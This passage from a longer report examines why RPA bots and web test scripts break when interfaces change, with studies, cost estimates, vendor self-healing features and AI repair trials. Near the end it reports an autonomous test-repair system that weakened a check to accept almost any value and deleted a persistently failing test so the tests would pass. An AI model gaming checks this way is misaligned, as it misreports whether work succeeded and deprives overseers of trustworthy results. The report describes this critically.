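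Newer tools have not removed the problem. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026) studied tests written for Playwright and Cypress, two browser-testing tools that let testers find elements by visible text or role as well as by ID. The researchers took 580 places in four projects where somebody had changed a locator, and put the old locator back into the updated test. The test failed in 449 cases (77 percent), so most of these repairs were necessary. More than half of the failures came from one project, and the study covers only locators that somebody changed, so it doesn't measure how often locators break in general.

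### A hundred and twenty public websites

Hammoudi used applications she could install on her own machine. Zhang, Yao and colleagues, in *Who's to Blame?* (2025), tested scripts on live public websites, including shops, travel agencies and car dealers. They started from Mind2Web, a mid-2023 dataset of tasks people carried out on real websites, with recordings of their actions and copies of the pages. They turned the longest task from each of 120 sites into a Selenium script. For every element, a program picked the locator that testers consider least likely to change, starting with the ID and using position in the page only as a last resort.

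In late 2024 the researchers ran the scripts on the live sites, and all 120 failed. They repaired each script until it passed at least twice and recorded the causes of failure, often more than one per script. Fragile or ambiguous locators contributed to the failure of 99 scripts. Another 69 failures, some in the same scripts, involved what the researchers call an incidental update, a small interface change that was a side effect of unrelated work.

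Scripts decay more slowly than the failure of all 120 suggests. Zhang and colleagues built the scripts after the fact and never ran them on the 2023 versions of the sites, so some might have failed even then. Limitations of Selenium itself, such as not scrolling a button fully into view, contributed to 66 of the failures. The researchers also chose the longest task on each site, which gave every script more steps that could fail.

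The researchers ran the scripts again about six months after the repairs, and 98 of the 120 failed. This is cleaner evidence, because every script had worked at the start. If the scripts broke at a steady rate, about a quarter of those still working broke each month, and half had broken after two and a half months. The buyers in the HfS report had looked for systems that would stay the same for 12 to 18 months.

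Incidental updates caused 50 of the 98 new failures and locator design caused 24, about three quarters in total. That is close to Hammoudi's share for locators, although the two studies sort causes differently. Better locators might not have prevented many of these failures, because the incidental updates often altered or removed IDs, or even attributes that developers add specially for tests, which testers tend to trust most. Zhang and colleagues also had an AI model try to repair the 98 scripts, with considerable success.

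### Failures that no selector can prevent

Even if a selector finds the right button, pressing it may no longer be the correct step, or the script may press it at the wrong time.

Sometimes the business process itself has changed. Ledger might start to require a cost centre for every invoice. The script fills in its four values and presses Save, and the program rejects the invoice. A person has to decide which cost centre to use before anyone can repair the script. Zhang and colleagues traced 30 of the original 120 failures, and 12 of the 98 later ones, to steps that sites had added, removed or modified. In Hammoudi's study, 5 percent of breakages came from inputs that the new version required and the test did not supply, and another 7 percent from options that had been removed from a drop-down list.

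Stale data was also a cause in 42 of the original failures. A script that books a hotel room for a date in 2023 cannot work in 2024, even if the site has not changed. For bots, the more common problem is input that arrives in a different form. *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation implementation* (Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel, 2024) quotes an interviewed consultant who said that changes in source data could make constant rework necessary and "ruin the business case".

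Timing failures are harder to diagnose because the script may work on one run and fail on the next. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the travel site Agoda, where a customer chooses each child's age from a list. When the script opens the second child's list, the first child's list may still be in the page for a moment. If the script finds "7 years old" in the old list and that list then disappears, the click fails. The scripts already waited for each element to appear, but 24 of the original failures happened at least partly because the script acted before other parts of the page had settled.

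*SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a test of web agents that reuse stored procedures, similarly distinguishes changes to the interface from changes in the running program's state. It argues that repairing a stored script cannot account in advance for a change in state, because the fault is not in the script. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) lists many such faults for bots, including failed logins, missing folders, full disks and applications that time out, and advises analysts to plan for them in the workflow.

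### How far the figures apply to bots

RPA scripts for web pages break in almost the same way as web tests. An RPA selector uses the same IDs, labels, surrounding panels and positions as a tester's locator, so the same changes break it. Three of Hammoudi's eight applications were also the kind of program that bots work in: Dolibarr (sales and purchases), MyCollaboration (customers and projects) and YourContacts (which includes invoices and stock). Locators caused 72 percent of the breakages in those three, almost the same share as overall.

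The speed at which scripts break carries over less well. Travel sites and online shops probably change more often than a company's accounting program, and a firm may be able to choose when to install updates. A bot that works only in a stable desktop program might run for a year without trouble. But a bot that looks up payments on a customer's web portal faces much the same problems as the scripts that Zhang and colleagues tested. A bot on a remote desktop also has the problems of working from pixels.

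There is little direct evidence about bots. Kraus and colleagues interviewed six consultants, and three described constant changes in the surrounding programs as a considerable challenge. One said that every change to the user interface meant correcting the bot's code. Another had seen small changes to an outside website's code impair a bot. The consultants were experienced, but six interviews are too few to show how often such changes cause problems.

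Firms do measure how often their bots succeed, and *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023) gives figures for real processes, mostly at banks. In two personnel processes, Blue Prism bots succeeded in 69 percent of 420 cases in one and 82 percent of 380 in the other. These rates do not separate failures caused by changed screens from those caused by bad data or cases outside the rules, so they cannot confirm that locators cause three quarters of RPA problems.

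### Who pays when the screen changes

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers often change web applications without considering the effect on automated tests. Developers have little reason to consider it. When a vendor renames a button to make its program a little clearer, the people who use the program adapt in seconds, but a script that looks for the old name fails and its owner has to deal with the problem. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it.

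Suppose 500 firms run bots on Ledger, each with one script that presses Save. While tidying the code, a developer at Ledger's vendor takes a minute to rename the button from btnSave to btnPost. If each firm spends two hours finding the fault, correcting the selector and testing the result, the customers spend 1,000 hours in total. The vendor may never hear about it, or even know that the bots exist, because the bots log in as ordinary employees.

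With an API, the vendor publishes the names that other programs should use, and customers can reasonably expect a warning before those names change. The vendor made no such promise about btnSave, which the analyst found in the element tree and used in the script. The tree exists largely for screen readers, but that does little to keep its names stable, because a screen reader reads out the new label and a blind clerk adapts as a sighted one would.

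Software testers are in a better position because they often work for the company that makes the application. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers give every interactive element a stable attribute for tests and check before each release whether interface changes will break any scripts. An accounts department has little influence over Ledger's vendor and even less over a customer's web portal. Some site owners do not want bots at all. The researchers dropped 17 of the 137 sites in their dataset because the sites had closed or because defences against automated visitors kept interfering.

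Within a firm, one department's changes can also disrupt another's work. An IT department may move the bots' virtual machines to a new display driver or Windows theme without any complaints from staff. The accounts department discovers the problem the next morning, when 270 invoices are still in the queue.

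## What upkeep cost customers and vendors, 2016 to 2022

When a bot stops, somebody has to find the fault, repair the script and clear the queue. The invoice firm's estimated payback periods left out this work. They were just over six months with clerks paid $80,000 a year and 20 months with offshore clerks paid $30,000.

If an analyst earning $80,000 a year also spends half of every week maintaining the bot, payback takes eight and a half months with the expensive clerks. With the offshore clerks, the yearly gain falls from $48,000 to $8,000, and payback takes ten years.

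Buyers had little warning of upkeep costs. *Robotic Process Automation – A Systematic Literature Review and Assessment Framework* (2020) lists 13 publications that stress RPA's low cost or high return. It singles out only one of them for separating the cost of setting up a bot, which is low, from the cost of maintaining it, which can be high.

### Two bots that worked and went no further

One company needed the equivalent of two analysts for one bot, four times the half an analyst mentioned above. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with business leaders who had run RPA projects and describes two of the cases. Wornow and colleagues were proposing an AI system to replace RPA, so they had a reason to pick projects that had disappointed. The figures are the interviewees' own.

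One large company that sells to other businesses signed a $150,000 contract with an RPA vendor to automate a single invoicing workflow, paid consultants another $100,000, and assigned three full-time employees to connect the bot to its systems. The bot took more than 12 months to go live. The workflow was hard to define precisely, and building the bot required learning the vendor's own programming tools.

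The bot was 60 percent accurate at first and 95 percent accurate after six more months of work. Five people working with it could then do what had taken 20. But one wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the company had two full-time employees monitor the bot continuously, fix faults, add new invoice formats and inspect the results. An outside firm also reviewed batches by hand.

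Wornow and colleagues do not say whether the two monitors were among the five, so the saving was 13 to 15 people. At $80,000 each, 13 people cost about $1 million a year. The contract, the consultants and a year's work by three employees cost roughly $490,000. On those assumptions, the bot earned back its set-up cost within about six months of working properly, not counting the outside reviewers' fees.

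The company still decided not to automate anything else with RPA. It had found the project too painful, and only about half of the other workflows it wanted to automate seemed feasible. Upkeep had not wiped out the savings on this workflow, but a smaller one might have needed nearly as much set-up and monitoring while replacing far fewer people.

In the other case, a hospital used a bot to help the department that collects payment from insurers. Developing it took about 18 months and tens of thousands of dollars, because staff and the vendor had to break each workflow down into steps that applied every time. The bot handled two narrow workflows, for one insurer and one department, and saved about 0.2 full-time-equivalent staff.

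Quarterly updates to the hospital's electronic health record and constant changes to insurers' websites broke the bot. Eventually the hospital built a custom API for the bot, the direct connection that RPA was supposed to make unnecessary. The hospital was short of staff, so it paid the vendor to oversee the bot, but its own managers still reviewed the output.

At $80,000 a year per full-time equivalent (FTE), 0.2 FTEs is worth $16,000 a year. Even if the bot had cost only $20,000, the hospital would have needed 15 months to recover the money with no upkeep. O2 required savings of at least three FTEs, so it would not have built the bot.

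The paper's summary attributes the 60 percent starting accuracy to both organisations, but only the invoice case includes an accuracy figure. People now use that figure as a statistic about RPA in general, although it describes one bot.

### Cheap to record, expensive to repair

Vendors promoted recording as the quick way to make a bot. In *Capture-Replay vs. Programmable Web Testing*, Leotta, Clerissi and colleagues (2013) measured how much upkeep recorded tests need later. Two of the researchers, working as a pair, built the same tests twice for each of six open-source web applications, recording one set in Selenium IDE and programming the other in Java.

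The programmed tests used "page objects", pieces of code that each hold the locators for one page and are shared by every test that visits it. The pair then ran both sets of tests on a later major release and timed the repairs.

| Application | Recording (minutes) | Repairing recordings | Programming (minutes) | Repairing programs | Releases until programming is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
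| MantisBT | 181 | 113 | 383 | 95 | 11.2 |
| PPMA | 68 | 71 | 98 | 55 | 1.9 |
| Claroline | 161 | 94 | 239 | 46 | 1.6 |
| Address Book | 77 | 92 | 153 | 54 | 2.0 |
| MRBS | 79 | 120 | 133 | 72 | 1.1 |
| Collabtive | 291 | 114 | 383 | 79 | 2.6 |

The last column shows the extra programming time divided by the time saved at each release. For Claroline, programming took 78 minutes longer and saved 48 minutes per release, so the savings make up for the extra time after 1.6 releases. This assumes that repairs for every later release take as long as those for the one measured.

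Across the six applications, the pair spent 857 minutes recording tests and 604 minutes, or 70 percent as long, repairing them after a single release. Repairing the programmed tests took 29 percent as long as writing them. Three of the recorded sets took longer to repair than to record.

Most of the difference comes from duplication, because a recorder stores a button's locator again in every test that presses the button. The recorded tests contained 2,735 locators, 727 of which needed changing. The programmed tests contained 487 and needed 162 changes. Blue Prism's small reusable flowcharts reduce duplication as page objects do, but an analyst who records each bot separately doesn't get that benefit.

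MantisBT was the exception because more than half of its page objects served only one or two tests, so repairing one of those objects helped at most two tests. A firm that automates many unrelated tasks in different programs has much the same problem.

Leotta and colleagues deliberately chose major releases, in one case more than four years apart, and found that 80 to 100 percent of the recorded tests for each application needed repair. In Hammoudi's study, about one in twenty broke per update. A firm that postpones small updates can expect to make many repairs at once instead of a few at a time.

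The timings come from two junior developers testing software, and they leave out training, which is a large part of the cost of bots. The consultancy EY estimated in *Get ready for robots* (2016) that most business users could automate a simple process after a day or two of instruction. An analyst needed at least two weeks in a classroom and then two to three months of supervised work to build bots good enough for daily use.

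### Why the bill grew with the number of bots

If 5 percent of a firm's scripts break each month, a firm with ten scripts has one repair every two months, which whoever built the bots can fit in between other jobs. A firm with 200 scripts has ten repairs a month. Broken bots usually took a day to fix, according to QA Financial's account of a survey that Forrester ran for Tricentis, a maker of testing and automation tools, so ten repairs would take up half of one person's working time. Zhang and colleagues found a much higher monthly rate of breakage on public websites, about a quarter. If all 200 scripts worked on public websites and broke at that rate, repairing them would take two and a half people working full time.

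This count leaves out monitoring, which took two people at the invoice company. It also assumes that breakages are spread evenly over time, but an update to the company's ERP system can simultaneously stop every script that uses it.

Upkeep depends more on the number of different scripts than on the number of robots. O2 ran 15 core processes on more than 160 robots, so an analyst who repaired one script put several robots back to work, and the company needed only three developers. Savings grow with the volume of transactions, while repairs grow with the number of scripts and screens. Maintenance that takes a tenth of one person's time uses up half the saving on a process that saves 0.2 FTEs, but only about 3 percent of the saving on a process that saves three.

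Vendors usually charged a licence fee per robot, and customers paid for repairs. The invoice firm pays the same fee whether its robot enters 270 invoices a night or stops at the first one, and also pays the analyst who mends the script. If the vendor charged for each invoice entered, it would lose revenue every night the robot was down, and so have a direct reason to make scripts last. Under the usual contract, the vendor lost revenue only later, if the customer tired of repairs and bought no more licences.

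Poor design even raised the vendor's income, because customers needed more bots. Deloitte, which sells automation planning, compares two banks in *The robots are ready. Are you?* One planned its system carefully and used about 150 bots to do the work of at least 400 people, while a competitor needed about 500 bots for the same work.

Customers could pay someone else to maintain their bots, as the hospital did. In Deloitte's 2020 survey, 64 percent of respondents bought some automation as a service, most often bot building, followed by bot management and upkeep. According to iTnews' *RPA market to reach $22 billion by 2025*, Forrester expected customers to spend $16 billion on RPA services in 2025 and $6 billion on the software itself. The forecast gives no separate figure for upkeep, because services include building bots as well as repairing them, but licences were expected to make up only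 about a quarter of the total cost.

### Where the failure figures came from

The software company Pegasystems polled 509 decision makers at businesses that used bots (*Survey*, 2019). Eighty-seven percent reported some bot failures, though 44 percent called the amount small and only 6 percent called it quite large. Forty-one percent said managing the bots took more time and resources than they had expected.

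Tricentis' *Study finds a significant impact of ineffective bot resiliency, uncontrolled shadow IT* (2020), a press release about the Forrester survey, reports that 45 percent of firms dealt with broken bots at least weekly, but gives no sample size. IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users* reports a figure of 69 percent from a May 2022 survey for Robocorp, another RPA vendor.

Neither weekly figure comes with the number of bots in use, so we can't tell from them how reliable a typical bot was. If a firm with 100 bots has one break a week, each bot fails about once in two years on average, whereas the same record at a firm with two bots is a serious problem because each fails about every two weeks.

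The best-known statistic, that 30 to 50 percent of initial RPA projects fail, comes from EY's 2016 paper, where the consultancy wrote that it had seen "as many as 30 to 50%" fail. EY did not describe a sample or define failure. It also explained that companies often called it in after a first attempt had gone wrong, so it probably saw more failures than most. EY's notice for *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) leaves out this caution and attributes the range to "an EY study".

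In the sentence after the figure, EY wrote that the failures do not reflect on the technology. People who quote the figure as proof that the technology was brittle also leave this out. EY listed ten common mistakes, and changing screens are not among them. Most concern management, such as starting without a business case, choosing a very complex process, or leaving the business without a plan for who would run the robots. In one example, three such mistakes together stretched a job of two to four weeks to 10 to 15 weeks.

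The claim that few firms got past 50 robots goes back to Deloitte's September 2017 survey. Of 424 respondents, 3 percent, or about 13, had more than 50 robots in service. But only 53 percent had started using RPA, so the share among those was nearer 6 percent. The survey's figures on whether RPA had met expectations come from just 32 respondents.

*Two-thirds of businesses used automation to respond to pandemic* gives the share that had reached scale as 4 percent in 2018, 8 percent in 2019 and 13 percent in 2020. The 13 percent can't be compared directly with the 3 percent from the 2017 survey, because Deloitte had changed its measure of scale by 2019. The 2017 survey counted robots, but in *Automation with intelligence*, the report on the 2019 survey of 523 executives, the top group had 51 or more automations. O2 had three times as many robots as the earlier threshold required, but with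 15 core processes it might have missed the later one, depending on how it counted automations.

Fifty is also an arbitrary number. A mid-sized firm may have only ten tasks worth automating, in which case stopping at ten is not a failure.

### Programmes that lasted

Some firms kept their bots for years and gained from them. At the European energy supplier, a first attempt failed in the mid-2000s. Another division licensed ten robots in 2008, and the company had 85 by 2012 and 300 by 2014. In 2015, Lacity and colleagues found that the robots were doing the work of about 600 people.

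The study highlights that two controllers ran all 300 robots, but that figure understates the staff. The central team had about nine people, including four developers, and three other business units had teams of two to four. That makes 15 to 21 people, or one for every 29 to 40 people whose work the robots did. Even counting all of them, upkeep and development used only a small part of the saving. When a screen gained a new menu item or button, the team had to reconfigure the robot. But it kept a library of reusable parts, which by 2015 had cut development times by 30 to 40 percent. Blue Prism sponsored this research too.

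Starting in January 2020, Telkomsel, Indonesia's largest telecommunications company, automated around 100 processes with RPA and document-reading software. Deloitte reports that this saved more than 110,000 hours a month in 2021, the work of nearly 700 full-time employees. Deloitte collects such stories from clients and automation experts, and it doesn't give Telkomsel's costs.

Broader surveys also had some positive results. In the Pegasystems poll, 67 percent of respondents found bots more effective than expected and 8 percent found them less effective. In Deloitte's survey of 479 executives in 2021 and 2022, organisations past the pilot stage reported an average cost reduction of 32 percent, up from 24 percent in 2020. But more than half of the respondents had never calculated their savings, so the average leaves out many programmes, perhaps the weaker ones. For organisations still running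 pilots, the average payback period lengthened from 16 months to 22.

### Why programmes stalled

Respondents to Deloitte's surveys blamed their own processes more than the software. In four consecutive surveys, they ranked process fragmentation, where different offices do the same job in different ways, as the top barrier. They also ranked a lack of IT readiness high.

Organisations that studied the problem tended to find causes they could address. EY and Deloitte advise companies on planning, and found poor planning. Tricentis sells tools that need little scripting, and found that firms with heavily scripted bots suffered more when bots broke. Wornow and colleagues were building an AI system that could read a screen, and their interviewees complained of bots that failed when a screen changed. Any of these findings may be right, but the ranking of causes depends on the people and questions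 chosen.

The causes also interact. A firm whose offices handle invoices in five different ways needs five scripts, and each one breaks separately. The hospital chose a process too small to justify the cost of upkeep, but automating it might have been worthwhile with a bot that broke less often.

Governance affects how much each repair costs. UiPath lists weak governance among the reasons that deployments fail, and notes that many customers expect robots to run without support after installation. In the Tricentis survey, only one firm in five had a central automation team, and most did not know the total cost of their RPA programme. Without such a team, a firm finds out that a screen has changed when the bot stops. The energy supplier, by contrast, had developers on hand to fix its bots and a control room for monitoring them.

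Brittle scripts therefore seem to have stalled programmes mainly by making small processes uneconomic to automate. Automating large, uniform processes saved enough to cover repairs. Once a firm had automated its few large processes, each new script saved less than the last but needed about as much maintenance.

### The vendors' rise and fall in value

The market was growing quickly when these complaints began. RPA software revenue rose 63 percent in 2018 to $846 million, according to Gartner figures quoted by Pegasystems. At their peaks, UiPath, Blue Prism and Automation Anywhere were together worth more than $40 billion, iTnews reports.

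UiPath listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2021 at $56 a share, which valued it at about $29 billion, or nearly 50 times its revenue of $608 million in the year to January 2021. By the end of 2022 its shares cost less than $13. SS&C Technologies, an American company that sells software to financial firms, bought Blue Prism in March 2022 for about £1.25 billion. That was some 26 times Blue Prism's value when it floated in 2016, although Blue Prism had issued new shares in the meantime.

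UiPath's revenue rose by about three quarters in two years, to $1.06 billion in the year to January 2023, which suggests that broken scripts had not driven customers away. Its share price, meanwhile, lost about three quarters of its listing value, as investors paid far less for each dollar of sales.

Higher interest rates explain part of that. They reduce what distant profits are worth today, and a price of 50 times revenue depends almost entirely on distant profits. Shares in many fast-growing software companies fell sharply in 2022 for this reason. But UiPath ended 2021 below its listing price, before the US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. Some investors were probably expecting the rise, and others may have decided that they had paid too much.

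The slowdown in sales growth is harder to dismiss. UiPath's revenue grew by 81 percent in the year to January 2021, 47 percent in the next year and 19 percent in the one after. Growth could have slowed because customers had already automated their best processes and were tired of repairs, or because they had found a cheaper supplier, such as Microsoft. In March 2021, a few weeks before UiPath went public, Microsoft began offering Windows 10 users its desktop automation tool at no extra cost, though firms still paid for unattended bots.

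Forrester's *Unleashing Time And Cost Savings With Microsoft Power Automate RPA*, a study that Microsoft commissioned, promotes the product as a way to automate work across programs without buying additional software. It estimates savings for Microsoft's customers, so it cannot show how many sales rivals lost. Microsoft's scripts also depended on selectors and stored images, so a customer who switched might pay less for licences but still had to pay somebody to repair the scripts.

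## Vendors' attempts to make scripts sturdier

To reduce repairs, RPA vendors and software-testing researchers gave scripts extra ways to find a button when its selector breaks. These fallbacks prevent stops, but they also make a script more likely to press the wrong button and report success.

### Anchors and approximate matches

An anchor is a second element near the target that helps identify it. The text boxes on a form may look the same to a program, but the labels beside them differ, so a script can look for the box next to "Invoice date". When an analyst points at an element, UiPath's studio automatically looks for an anchor to the left of or above a text box, to the right of a check box, or inside a button. The analyst can use up to three anchors. On a form with billing and shipping addresses, for example, two boxes have the label "Zip code", so the script also needs the section title.

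A fuzzy selector accepts attributes that roughly match the stored ones. UiPath measures the difference with Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. A common similarity score divides this distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. UiPath's scores will differ from this because they cover all the attributes in a selector.

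Suppose Ledger's invoice form has fields called "Invoice date" and "Invoice due date", and the vendor renames the first to "Issue date". Turning "Invoice date" into "Issue date" takes five single-character changes, and the longer name has 12 characters, so the renamed field scores 1 − 5/12 = 0.58. "Invoice due date" differs from the stored name by four characters out of 16, so it scores 0.75, which makes the wrong field the better match.

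The analyst sets the lowest score that the script will accept, anywhere from 0.4 to 1. The default is 0.5.

| Lowest accepted score | Fields that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both | The wrong field has the higher score |
| 0.6 | "Invoice due date" only | The script types the date into the wrong field |
| 0.8 | Neither | The script stops |

Making the match slightly stricter doesn't help here, because it rules out the right field first. Real scores can be just as hard to separate. In a sample error message from UiPath, the form options "Use Amount", "Use Both" and "Use Piece Count" score 84, 83 and 82 percent.

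UiPath recommends combining fuzzy selectors with anchors. Its newer selector editor labels the fuzzy search "Find all matches" because the anchor is supposed to identify the right one among several candidates. The editor also lets the analyst choose exact or approximate matching for each attribute, for example to require the same label but allow a changed ID.

### Several locators and a vote

A change that breaks one locator often leaves others working. *Using Multi-Locators to Increase the Robustness of Web Test Cases* (Leotta, Stocco and colleagues, 2015) has five locators vote on where an element is. In its example, a web page lists a person's name, surname and phone number. A new version adds gender in the third row and moves the phone number to the fourth. Three locators look in the third row and find the gender, while the other two search for the number itself and find it, so the wrong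 field wins if each locator has one vote.

Leotta and colleagues therefore gave each locator a weight, an estimate of the probability that it is right. A candidate's score is 1 minus the product of (1 − weight) for every locator that selected it. Three locators, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9, selected the gender field, so it scored 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.9625. Two locators, each with a weight of 0.9, selected the phone number, so it scored 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 and won.

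The test covered 675 elements in six web applications, each after a major release. The best single locator failed on 78 elements and the weighted vote on 55. All five locators were wrong for 46 elements, so a better voting rule could have fixed at most nine more. The vote found nothing in 30 of its 55 failures and picked the wrong element in the other 25. In an RPA script, the first kind of failure would visibly stop the run, while the second could go unnoticed.

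The method can also repair the locators that lost the vote by generating new versions of them. Of its 914 repairs, 93 percent were correct. The other 66 pointed locators at the wrong element, including seven that had been correct before the repair.

Later methods used more of the page. *Erratum* (Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues, 2021) matches the whole old page to the whole new one. It first finds elements that are easy to recognise, such as a menu, and uses them to locate the items inside. On more than 83,000 locators, it was on average 67 percent more accurate than WATER, an older tool that looks for the single most similar element.

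Nass, Alégroth and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation*, replaced the vote with one weighted similarity score. Their method, Similo, failed on 72 of 598 elements from 40 of the most popular websites. Voting failed on 146, even though the researchers assumed it would succeed whenever any one locator was right. Without a minimum score, however, a method that always returns the most similar element will return a wrong one when the right one is gone.

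### Pictures and trained detectors

UiPath's scripts can also search a screenshot. Image matching accepts a similarity score of 0.8 or higher by default. UiPath's Computer Vision feature uses a model trained to recognise buttons, text boxes and labels, so a colour change is less likely to break it.

With four methods available, analysts were unsure which one a script would use. In the UiPath forum thread *Seletors in modern activities*, a user asked about this and got conflicting answers. One quoted UiPath's documentation, according to which the script used the fastest method. A UiPath employee then explained that the documentation was wrong. Version 23.4, from 2023, tried the strict selector first. If that failed, it added the fuzzy selector, and if both failed, it turned on computer vision and image matching together.

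The employee saw two problems with this. Image matching "sometimes can hallucinate", finding a button that isn't there. Computer vision was a good fallback, but it hid faults in the selectors because nobody got a warning. Selectors could keep breaking in many scripts, and the customer might not find out until a change caused computer vision to fail too.

Version 23.10 gave selectors priority. Computer vision now runs only after the selectors time out, and image matching comes last and is off by default. If a fallback finds the element, the log shows a warning and suggested replacement selectors. With a 30-second limit, waiting for one broken selector would add two and a quarter hours to a run of 270 invoices. Customers can turn off this wait, in which case all the methods share one time limit.

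### Selectors written in words

A semantic selector describes what an element is for, such as "the button that submits the form", and a language model finds the element that fits. UiPath first added semantic selectors as a repair method, according to its *Healing Agent release notes* (2025), and analysts can now also use them as the main way to find an element. The model works from the page's element tree. UiPath does not yet support semantic selectors based on images, so semantic selectors cannot find elements on a remote desktop that shows only a picture.

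A language model can match labels that a comparison of spelling can't. If a form's labels change from "Name" and "Surname" to "First name" and "Last name", a fuzzy selector looking for "Name" has two similar candidates, but a language model can tell that "First name" replaced "Name".

Whether the script clicks the right button depends on how the analyst worded the description. Suppose again that Ledger's vendor turns the Save button into "Save as draft" and adds a Post button for finished invoices. "The button that saves the invoice" now fits the draft button better, so the script would leave every invoice unfinished. "The button that enters the invoice in the accounts" should lead to Post. When the analyst wrote the selector, there was only one button, and both descriptions fit it.

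UiPath rates semantic selectors "high" for tolerating change and traditional selectors "low", but gives no measurements. It also advises customers to keep traditional selectors as the main method for screens that rarely change.

### Self-healing and approval

A fallback finds the button for one run. Self-healing also proposes a new selector to replace the broken one. UiPath (2025) made its version, Healing Agent, generally available in May 2025.

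When a step fails, Healing Agent tries several strategies and compares their results to avoid picking the wrong element. In an example from UiPath's *Recovery strategies*, a web page changes "Sign in with another account" to "Log in with another account", and Healing Agent generates a selector with the new text. It can also wait for a slow page, minimise a window that belongs to another program, or close a pop-up. But if Ledger's pop-up warns that an invoice number already exists, closing it may let the firm pay the same bill twice.

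UiPath's *Setup* explains that customers can choose how much Healing Agent does by itself. In recommendation-only mode, the run still fails and a developer gets a suggested fix. With self-healing on, the bot uses the fix immediately and continues, so an unattended overnight run can enter 270 invoices with a selector that nobody has approved. In both modes, the script itself changes only after a developer compares the old target with the new one and selects Apply.

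Other vendors made the same choice. According to Oracle's *Configure AI-Assisted Self-Healing Robots*, robots built with its software apply the AI's fix during the run, and a person can check the fix before it goes into a new version. Collab365's *Microsoft tests AI that tries to fix broken desktop flows* reports that Microsoft began a public preview of self-healing in Power Automate on 18 May 2026. The feature gives two language models a picture of the missing element, the title of its window and an image of the whole desktop.

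Microsoft's *Self-healing (preview)* warns that the feature might "identify an unintended UI element". Unlike an earlier version, the preview doesn't require the user to confirm a repair. Power Automate's web portal doesn't show the details of repairs, so to see them an administrator has to change a setting on the machine that ran the bot and read the log files there.

Automation Anywhere's version has more explicit safeguards. According to its *Generative Recorder FAQs*, the proposed path must lead to exactly one element of the right type, so a script entering a date will accept a text box but not a button. When the tool searches by image, its confidence must also reach a threshold, or the script stops. These checks would not catch the mix-up between Ledger's two date fields, because both are text boxes and each has its own path.

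The audit log records the line where each fix took place, but an unattended run shows no notice. Automation Anywhere also stores successful fixes and reuses them in later runs, which saves time and model calls. A wrong fix that passed the checks could therefore be repeated every night until somebody read the log.

Self-healing also starts only when a step fails. If a script clicks the second button and that button is Cancel, or a fuzzy selector wrongly matches the due date, the step completes without an error and self-healing doesn't start.

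### How quickly somebody has to notice

Suppose a firm has 100 broken selectors a year and an analyst takes two hours to repair each one, or 200 hours in all. If self-healing repairs 93 percent correctly, as in the 2015 voting study, it saves roughly 186 hours.

Each of the seven wrong fixes might send bad data into the accounts. At 270 invoices a day and two minutes to check each one, every day that a wrong fix goes unnoticed adds nine hours of checking, or 63 hours for all seven. After three days, the checking has used up the 186 hours saved. If the wrong fixes go unnoticed for 20 working days, as in the earlier example of the swapped dates, the checking takes 1,260 hours.

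The real balance may be better, since many wrong fixes would stop the script a step or two later, or worse, since these figures leave out late fees and wrong payments. The vendors' manuals describe safeguards but give no figures for how often a wrong fix gets past them. A firm can probably benefit from self-healing if it reads the healing log every morning, but it takes a much bigger risk if it turns self-healing on so that it can stop watching its bots.

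### Trials of automatic repair

For each of the 98 website scripts that had broken again after being fixed, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model the code, the error message, the line that failed, a screenshot with numbered boxes around the elements, and a list of those elements. The model did not see the old version of the page.

It fixed 81 of the 98 scripts, or 83 percent. The counts by cause add up to 80, one short of that total.

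| Cause of failure | Scripts | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental update to the interface | 50 | 46 |
| Locator design | 24 | 19 |
| Steps added, removed or changed | 12 | 10 |
| Outdated input data | 5 | 5 |
| Timing | 3 | 0 |
| Pop-up | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |

The model did well on the most common problems. It also repaired most scripts whose steps had changed, which a better selector could not have done. It failed on timing and pop-ups, but only four scripts had those problems, so this is weak evidence.

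Zhang and colleagues counted successes generously. The model could propose up to five fixes, and one working fix was enough. A tester can safely try five fixes on a travel site, but a bot trying five buttons in an accounting program might press Delete. A fix also only had to get the script past the step that had failed, which pressing the wrong button can sometimes do, and the script could still break later. The researchers tested one model once, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones.

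*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) uses scripts that collect current information from websites to answer 320 questions. About 5 percent of the scripts needed repair during the evaluation because a site had changed, and an AI repair agent got all of them running again. These scripts only read pages, so a mistake does less harm than it would in an accounting system. The agent runs only when a script crashes, returns nothing or gives an obviously invalid answer, so a plausible wrong answer would not trigger a repair.

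Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, reported worse results for a system that wrote and repaired its own tests for a large business application. Over 126 days, it got seven of ten groups of tests to pass. In one of the seven, it had replaced a check that a value was exactly 5 with a check that accepts almost anything except zero or an empty value. In another, it had deleted the test that kept failing. If those two are counted as failures, the success rate was 50 percent. Ten groups is a small sample, and in one of the three original failures the system produced no usable code for a long stretch.

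Comparing repair tools is difficult because each study uses its own scripts. Santos de Moura and colleagues published their 449 broken locators partly to solve this. Anyone can insert a proposed repair into the original test and see whether the test passes, so researchers can compare a voting method with a language model on the same cases.

Lee's results show that a passing test is still an incomplete measure. Suppose a bot checks that the total on the form equals the total on the invoice, and a changed screen makes the check fail. A model whose only goal is to get the script running could replace the check with one that only confirms the total isn't blank. Later runs would then pass even with the wrong amount. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to a check. The RPA vendors' tools mostly change how a script finds elements and how long it waits, so they are less likely to weaken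 a check.

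## How learned agents came to operate a desktop, 2022 to 2026

A self-healing script calls a model only after a step has failed, whereas a computer-use agent calls one at every step and has no selectors to repair. The firm gives the agent a goal in ordinary words, such as "enter the invoices from this mailbox in Ledger, and leave any from an unknown supplier for a clerk", and the model works out which clicks are needed.

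### One step at a time

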